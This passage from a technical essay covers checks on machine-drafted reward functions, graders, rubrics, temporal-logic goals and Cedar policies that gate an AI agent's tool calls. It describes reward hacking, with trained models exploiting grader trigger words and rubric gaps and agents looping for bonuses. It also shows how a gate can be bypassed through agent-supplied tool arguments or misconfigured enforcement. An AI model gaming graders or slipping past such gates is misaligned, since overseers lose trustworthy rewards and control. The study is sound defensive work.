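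Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, used this coefficient to test rewards drafted by Gemini 3. They knew the true reward for each task and scored the drafts on 500 trajectories. In the most favorable condition, Gemini 3 worked from a detailed description of the true reward, written by another model that had seen its code. Even then, the drafts often did no better than those written without any description of the objective.

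Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried an indirect method, EARS. Two models agree on a few measurable features, such as the number of critical patients and the strictness of a lockdown. EARS then invents pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features and asks which is better, and a program finds weights that fit the answers. In this comparison, a model gave the answers from the same detailed description:

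| True objective | Direct draft | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin: reduce health risks | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: reduce treatment costs and risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: balance speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Pandemic: strict, steady lockdowns | 0.58 | 0.71 |

If there are no ties, a score of 0.21 means the draft ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The traffic results suggest that trade-offs are the main difficulty. The model drafted a perfect reward for speed alone but a poor one when speed had to be balanced against safety, and EARS did little better. On a sixth objective, which balanced lockdown strictness against infections, EARS reached only 0.32. Each figure is an average of three runs, so small differences mean little.

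### Distances between reward functions

If someone already has a trusted reward function, a program can measure how far a draft is from it. Two reward functions can assign different numbers and still rank all policies alike, so subtracting one from the other doesn't work. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance between 0 and 1 that ignores such differences. EPIC first converts both functions to a standard form without potential-based shaping, then measures how closely the results correlate. The kettle reward with the added potential would be at distance 0 from the plain reward of 5 for shelving, while the version with the one-sided bonus would be at a distance greater than 0.

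According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), an exact calculation is feasible only in small environments because it needs the reward for every possible transition. The paper proposes a variant for sparse transition data. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC is sound. A sound measure would guarantee that, when two rewards are close, a policy chosen using one loses only a small share of what it could have earned under the other.

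These measures also need a reference, which is as hard to obtain here as it is for gate rules. Measuring the distance between two drafts instead would miss any mistake they share.

### Reward machines and temporal-logic goals

Some drafts are reward machines, which have more structure than ordinary code. A reward machine divides a task into stages and gives a reward when an event moves the agent from one stage to another. In *RM-VLM* (2026), a language model drafts a list of conditions, such as whether an object is in a certain place, and then drafts a reward machine for each task.

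The kettle task would have three stages: in hand, in the bin and on the shelf. A program can list every cycle in such a machine and add up the discounted rewards, so it would find the loop between hand and bin before any training. It could also report stages that the agent can never reach. But the machine depends on something else to recognise each event. *RM-VLM* uses a model that interprets images, and it treats that model's labels as possibly wrong. Because of such errors, a machine without a faulty cycle may still reward the agent for a kettle lying next to the bin.

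A goal can also be a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A robot that puts the kettle in the bin and takes it straight out satisfies "Eventually the kettle is in the bin" but not "Eventually the kettle is in the bin and stays there". Both formulas are well-formed and satisfiable, so a solver would not flag the first.

In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86.2% of the drafted formulas parsed, could be satisfied and weren't trivially true, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended formula, so about two-thirds of the formulas that passed these three checks were wrong. Results vary widely with the model and the test set. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports 78.6% correct for a 14-billion-parameter model with a grammar checker and retrieved examples.

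Many mistakes concern time. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which used 112 aerospace requirements, GPT-4o treated "unless" as a simple "not" when it meant "until". Newer models do better, and *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) finds their accuracy already useful in practice, but some of the formulas they still get wrong closely resemble correct ones. Asking the requirement's author to clarify also helps. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that translated 44.4% of requirements correctly by itself and 86.11% when a person could resolve ambiguities.

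### Short trial training

The remaining check is to train an agent briefly and see what it learns. Wang and colleagues trained for 500 episodes (attempts at the task) and looked for two warning signs. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggests that the agent is collecting bonuses without finishing the task. An average reward below 0.1 with a success rate below 10% suggests that the added reward may be too weak to guide the agent. The agent that walked in circles shows the first sign, and the language model then revises the draft.

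Both the warnings and the revisions have weaknesses. On KeyCorridor, switching off the first warning raised the success rate from 71% to 100%, apparently because false alarms had led the model to spoil good drafts. Lengthening the trials there from 300 to 800 episodes raised the final success rate from 49% to 100%. These tests used only three runs each. When Wang and colleagues gave the first draft the same guidance as the revisions, none of six comparisons across three models showed a statistically clear benefit from revising.

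A short trial can also mislead because the agent has had little training. According to *RHyVE* (2026), a reward that is useful early in training may later work against the task, so the draft that looks best after the trial may not be best for a full run. An agent may also need longer than the trial to find a loophole.

No study seems to have run static inspection, ranked trajectories, distance measures and trial training on the same set of drafted rewards, so it is unclear which finds the most errors or how much each adds to the others. For now, it makes sense to start with the checks that take little effort, such as running the code on dummy inputs, calculating the value of any repeatable bonus, and having the author rank a few trajectories that include deliberate attempts to cheat.

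### Drafted graders

Much language model training uses a grader, a program or model that checks whether an attempt succeeded, and its verdict serves as the reward. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model write graders for agent tasks without access to any attempts or solutions. They measured how well the verdicts agreed with those of the official graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their system scored 0.79 on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work.

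The drafted graders were mostly too strict. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Zhang and colleagues also gave the model a library of domain rules, because task descriptions can omit requirements, such as a confirmation for a refund. When the library came without advice such as keeping each check as loose as possible, the model wrote more checks, its graders rejected more correct work, and the τ²-bench score fell to 0.25.

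Official graders more often had the opposite fault, so Zhang and colleagues tested them before relying on them. A grader had to accept the reference solution and give the same verdicts in three runs. On some benchmarks, they also ran a mutant test on the grader, deleting its checks one at a time to see whether any attempt would reveal the missing check.

Having another model approve a grader is a poor substitute for running it. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), models wrote extra tests to close loopholes in coding tasks, and 61.9% of the tests were defective, usually because they rejected the correct solution. In one run, a model judged that the new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed one repair.

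### Errors that a learner can exploit

A grader's error rate is a poor guide to the harm it will do. Suppose a grader errs at random, accepting a share a of bad attempts and rejecting a share b of good ones. Good attempts then earn 1 − b on average and bad ones earn a, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − a − b. As long as the difference stays positive, the agent should still learn, only more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a model that reached 72% on a mathematics test although the rewards for 40% of its training questions were reversed, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. Another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so tolerance for these errors varies.

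An agent can learn to trigger errors that follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted such errors in graders, including one that accepted any answer containing a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the word was "python". When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage. A grader can therefore look accurate on ordinary answers and still ruin the training, so its tests should include answers written to fool it.

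### Drafted rubrics

For open-ended answers, the reward often comes from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a language model, the judge, checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated errors made by the judge from errors in the rubric. They trained models on medical and science questions with automatically generated rubrics and used three stronger models as a reference panel.

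At the start of training, the weaker of the two main judges, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria. As training went on, the errors became concentrated in the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% at the end. One common error was crediting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Another was crediting something the answer never stated, which *MetaRubric* (2026) calls vacuous credit.

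With a stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, but the answers still got worse in other ways. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

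Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause may be a gap in the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. *RubricArmor* (2026) also finds that models leave essential criteria out of rubrics or state them incompletely. A rubric writer can easily list the facts a good answer should contain but cannot list every way an answer might mislead. The model loses no reward for a fault the rubric omits, however accurately the judge applies its criteria.

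## When a checked draft may take effect

None of these checks proves that a draft matches its author's intentions, but at some point the shop has to decide whether to turn its gate on. Its argument for doing so might run as follows:

1. The draft has no anomaly that nobody has explained.
2. It gives the right answer on test cases that someone chose independently of the drafter.
3. Those cases resemble the ones the gate will meet in use.
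4. The gate executes what the shop checked.
5. The policy and the tools have not changed since.
6. Therefore, the draft may take effect.

The five premises are reasons for confidence, but even if they are all true, the gate may still get an untested case wrong. Small doubts about the premises also add up. If the shop is 95% sure of each one, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%.

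### Anomalies without an explanation

AWS's gate service shows how a company might establish the first premise. Once a Cedar draft passes the schema check, the service looks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. In one example, a permit requires a customer to have both gold and platinum status, when the author meant either. Another permit allows a discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order. When an AWS customer attaches policies to a gateway, the service analyses the whole set and refuses to attach the policies if it finds errors.

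A clean result establishes little, however, so the first premise can only rule drafts out. "Too permissive" here means allowing every request of some kind, not allowing more than the author wanted. For example, this check would not flag R5 in the refund draft, which permits a refund of any size for a damaged item, because R5 doesn't cover undamaged items.

People can also dismiss a finding without thinking. The service has a setting that ignores all findings, and a sample command in AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* uses it. Ignoring findings does little harm in a trial that blocks nothing, but the customer should run the analysis again before enforcing the policy. Recording who accepted each anomaly and why also helps a later reviewer question the decision.

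### Who chooses the test cases

AWS's other service, Automated Reasoning checks, compares a chatbot's answers with a formal policy. A test consists of an answer, usually with the question that prompted it, and the result a person expects: valid, invalid, or "satisfiable". "Satisfiable" means the answer could be true or false depending on facts not given.

The service can also generate test questions and answers from the same document as the policy, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). It can also build scenarios from the policy's definitions and ask a person whether each could happen, according to AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). The person's answers are independent evidence, but the choice of scenarios still depends on the draft. A scenario built from the refund draft's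 variables couldn't mention whether the item was returned. Staff who handle refunds and haven't read the draft would be a better source of cases, although they may misread an ambiguous clause in the same way as the model.

No independent evaluation of AWS's drafting service seems to exist, and AWS gives no figure for its claim that formal analysis makes the drafts more accurate. The closest evidence comes from an academic system, *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), in which a model turns each requirement into a small Cedar condition and a person or another model approves it. The program combines these conditions into floors (requests that the policy must allow) and ceilings (limits on what it may allow). A model then writes the policy, and a solver returns a counterexample whenever the policy violates a floor or ceiling.

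On 200 test cases with a known correct policy, drafts that a model wrote directly from the requirement were equivalent to the correct policy 66% of the time. AutoCedar, using the same model, reached 89%. It returned a policy in 197 cases, so 19 policies passed every check against an approved target and still differed from the correct policy. Some of these differences may come from the English requirements, which a model wrote.

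### Repairs that make the tests pass

In June 2026, AWS announced that its service could repair an Automated Reasoning policy that fails its tests. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, the service proposes a change, simulates its effect on the saved tests, and adjusts the change if they still fail. A person then sees the altered rules next to the old and new test results, and accepts or discards the whole proposal.

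The worked example concerns parental leave. Under the drafted policy, a part-time employee with 8 months' service qualifies, but the test expects the opposite. The other three tests pass. The program makes two changes:

- It deletes the rule "if service is at least 6 months, the employee is eligible".
- It adds the rule "if the employee is part-time, the employee is not eligible".

All four tests now pass, and AWS tells the customer to accept. But the deleted rule granted eligibility, so unless another rule also grants it, the policy can no longer confirm that a full-time employee with ten years' service qualifies. The service would label that answer "satisfiable" instead of "valid". Presumably none of the four tests covered such an employee.

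The program deleted the old rule because keeping both rules would have produced a contradiction for the part-time employee. A better repair would have limited the old rule to full-time staff. Both versions pass the tests, so the tests can't distinguish between them.

AWS advises customers to trust the test results over the list of changes, but in this case the problem appears only in the list of changes. AWS also warns that repair can make a rule diverge from the source document. To detect this, it offers a "fidelity report" that scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they reflect it. AWS treats a fall in accuracy as the warning sign, but deleting a rule may not lower the accuracy score, because the remaining rules can all be accurate. Customers should therefore watch the coverage score too.

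Another safeguard is to withhold some tests from the repair program and run them only after the repair. The person approving the change can also ask which cases each deleted rule used to decide. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) introduced references from each rule to the source text, which make that question easier to answer, though people are unreliable judges of formal rules.

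### What the 99% figure depends on

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for Automated Reasoning checks. The August 2025 announcement doesn't describe the test behind the figure, but a later post on policy repair defines it as the share of findings that are correct when the translation from ordinary language into logic is unambiguous.

That condition excludes the answers that are hardest to translate. If 80% of a chatbot's answers translate unambiguously, the service would give a correct finding for about 79% of all answers, even if it reached 99% accuracy on the unambiguous ones. AWS also doesn't specify whether a finding counts as correct if the rule behind it misstates the source document, as the repaired leave policy might.

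*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 99% soundness on datasets the system was not trained on. Soundness here reflects how rarely the system approves something wrong, so a system that approves very little can score well. This result comes from checks on a chatbot's answers and is not evidence that a Cedar draft for a tool-call gate is correct.

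### Test cases and real traffic

An early acceptance test shows how the third premise can fail. R1 was an expert system that worked out how to assemble VAX computers. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, recounts that 12 experts were supposed to examine 50 orders in each round of testing, but each of the five rounds used only the ten most recent orders. R1 passed and went into routine use, but a year later a human expert was still changing 40% to 50% of its configurations.

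The ten latest orders came from real use, but many were trivial, and nobody had looked for difficult ones. A random sample can also miss difficult cases. If one refund in 200 involves a damaged final-sale item, there is a 78% chance that 50 randomly chosen refunds will include none. The shop therefore needs some ordinary cases, to see how often the gate interferes with them, and some rare ones chosen because a mistake would be serious.

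AWS's log-only mode lets a customer try a policy on real requests. The service evaluates the policy and records the result but doesn't act on it. It also counts "decision flips", the requests that would have received a different verdict if the policy had been enforced. AWS treats a sustained count of zero as a sign that enforcement won't block current traffic.

A broken prohibition also scores zero. Suppose a rule forbids refunds on orders marked "final sale", but the shop's system writes "FINAL_SALE". The rule is valid Cedar but never matches anything, so it looks safe to enforce. A separate count of the rule's matches would also be zero, which should prompt the shop to test the rule with a request it ought to block.

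The count can mislead in another way, because the service compares each log-only policy with the policies already in force and ignores the other log-only ones. If the shop tried its whole refund draft this way on an otherwise empty gate, R4 would change no decisions, since the gate already refuses every refund by default. R2 would appear to allow refunds on final-sale items, because the comparison would ignore R4. For a first draft, the shop should instead put the whole policy engine in log-only mode, which evaluates the rules together. The gate then blocks nothing, so someone has to stop bad refunds during the trial.

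A log-only trial can't show how the agent would respond to a refusal, and neither can a replay of old transcripts. The trial also takes time, and customers can skip it. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends log-only testing before enforcement, but enforcement is the default, and AWS's tutorial for a refund tool starts with enforcement on.

### What the gate executes

A solver analyses a mathematical model of the rules, while the gate runs a program. Rushby pointed out in 1988 that the rules must mean the same thing in both. They didn't in the NASA backpack system, which worked only because of the order of its rules. Cedar reduces the risk of such a mismatch because its verdicts don't depend on rule order.

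The facts are a bigger concern. AWS notes that a customer's status can come from a login token, which the agent can't alter, but that a tool's arguments come from the agent's model. If "damaged" is an argument of the `refund` tool, an agent that wrongly sets it to true will get its refund even though the gate applied R5 exactly as written. The shop can prevent this by taking the fact from its order system or from the result of an earlier tool call.

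Units can cause the same kind of failure. AWS warns that amounts in the policy and the tool must use the same unit. If the shop's tool counts in cents, a limit of 200 allows refunds of up to $2.

Finally, the gateway has to be enforcing the policy on the agent's calls. A policy marked "active" has no effect if its engine is in log-only mode, and the gateway can't check calls that bypass it. The simplest safeguard is to send the live gateway one request it should allow and one it should block, then confirm that it allows the first and blocks the second.

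### Minimum and desired requirements

The shop can't test everything equally. Rushby proposed a way to set priorities that distinguishes minimum requirements, which define the worst performance allowed, from desired requirements, which define how well a system should perform.

Preece's example is a program that planned how to load army equipment onto aircraft. A desired requirement was that the plan be close to the best possible, which is hard to test because the best plan may not be known. He suggests putting numbers on it, such as 90% of plans within 15% of the optimum, but sees the same difficulty. A minimum requirement was that the aircraft stay balanced throughout unloading, including when crews dropped equipment by parachute. A separate program could test this by calculating the centre of gravity at each stage.

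In the refund policy, "never refund a final-sale item" is a minimum requirement. Desired requirements might include settling most complaints without a human colleague. Rushby thought that a system's acceptance might depend more on guarantees about how badly it could perform than on evidence of how well it usually performed.

It makes sense to check minimum requirements more heavily because breaking one does more damage, and the damage may be permanent. They are also easier to state exactly, so a solver can check them for every possible request, whereas quality usually has to be judged one case at a time.

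The objection is that people tend to read "what must never happen" as a list of forbidden actions, which a gate that blocks everything would satisfy. In some jobs, blocking is the more dangerous error. For example, an agent that can't record a patient's allergy may do more harm than one that records an unnecessary note. Staff also have a reason to switch off a gate that is too strict.

Rushby's division still holds despite these objections, but the list of minimum requirements should also include the few actions that must always remain possible. For the shop, P5 might belong on that list if the law entitles customers to a refund on damaged goods. AutoCedar's floors and ceilings show that a solver can check both that required actions remain possible and that forbidden ones stay blocked. How heavily to check a rule should depend on the harm an error would do, whether the error allows too much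 or too little.

### Rechecking after a change

Preece listed "Can we keep it right?" among the basic tests of a knowledge-engineering project. A specification that has passed its checks needs to be checked again after an edit, because the effect of an edit is easy to misjudge. In one of AWS's examples, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and an edit limits this exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. The edited rule is longer and looks stricter, but it now allows the discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the original rule refused.

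A solver can find such effects by comparing the old and new rule sets in both directions, as Vatsa and colleagues did with original and rebuilt cloud policies. If the two sets differ, someone has to decide whether the difference was intended, and a readable description can help them. Vatsa and colleagues also built a tool that describes in readable terms which requests a policy allows. In their user study, it raised accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%.

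Suppose the shop raises the limit in P2 from $200 to $250. The comparison should show only that refunds between those amounts no longer need a manager's approval. But P3 still requires approval above $200, so the written policy now contradicts itself. R6 would also keep the old limit, much like the half-updated rule in DISPLAN. The comparison would reveal neither problem, so the shop should also rerun all its saved tests and the anomaly checks on the whole rule set. Some of the expected answers will need updating, and a person should do that instead of copying whatever the new rules return.

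Asking a model to redraft the whole policy is riskier, because the model may change rules that nobody asked it to change. AutoCedar records which sentence each condition came from. After a correction, people reapprove only the affected conditions, but the solver checks the new policy against the complete set of floors and ceilings.

Tools can change when the policy doesn't. If a tool's schema changes, the service can validate the rules again, but a tool's behaviour can also change while its schema stays the same. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) made harmful versions of eight real tools but kept the original descriptions. Using evidence from running the tools, their system correctly classified 88% of 16 harmless and harmful tools. When it also analysed the source code, it found more risky behaviour but blocked more harmless tools. A company can reduce the problem by keeping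 each tool at a fixed version and repeating the tests before it accepts a new one, although this is difficult when an outside supplier runs the tool.

### When checking costs more than it saves

For an agent that books meeting rooms, all this may seem excessive. The worst likely mistake is a double booking, which somebody can fix in a minute. Checking is worth its cost C if

p × d × n × L > C

where p is the chance that the draft has a serious defect, d is the share of such defects that checking catches, n is the number of wrong decisions before anyone notices, and L is the average loss from each. Suppose p is 30% and d is 60%. If the booking agent makes 20 mistakes that cost $5 each, checking saves $18 on average. Three hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour would cost ten times as much. If a refund agent makes 40 mistakes at $150 each, the same checks save $1,080.

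The argument is sound for work that takes people's time, but automatic checks cost very little. On 100 of AutoCedar's benchmark tasks, a single draft without feedback cost 1.4 cents on average and met the formal target in 85 tasks. The full cycle of checking and redrafting cost 5.8 cents and met the target in all 100. These tasks came with a target, so the figures exclude the work of writing and approving one. Even so, a company has little reason to skip the schema check or the search for impossible rules, even when the agent's job is trivial.

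The number of mistakes, n, is also easy to underestimate because a gate repeats an error on every matching request, and an error that allows too much may go unnoticed for months. Mistakes can also become more harmful. If someone later lets the booking agent email guests outside the company, a bad rule could allow it to reveal who is meeting whom.

For low-stakes agents, a company can reasonably run every automatic check, try a handful of requests that the gate must allow or block, and skip the expert panels and weeks of log-only testing. It should reconsider that choice whenever the agent gets a new tool.
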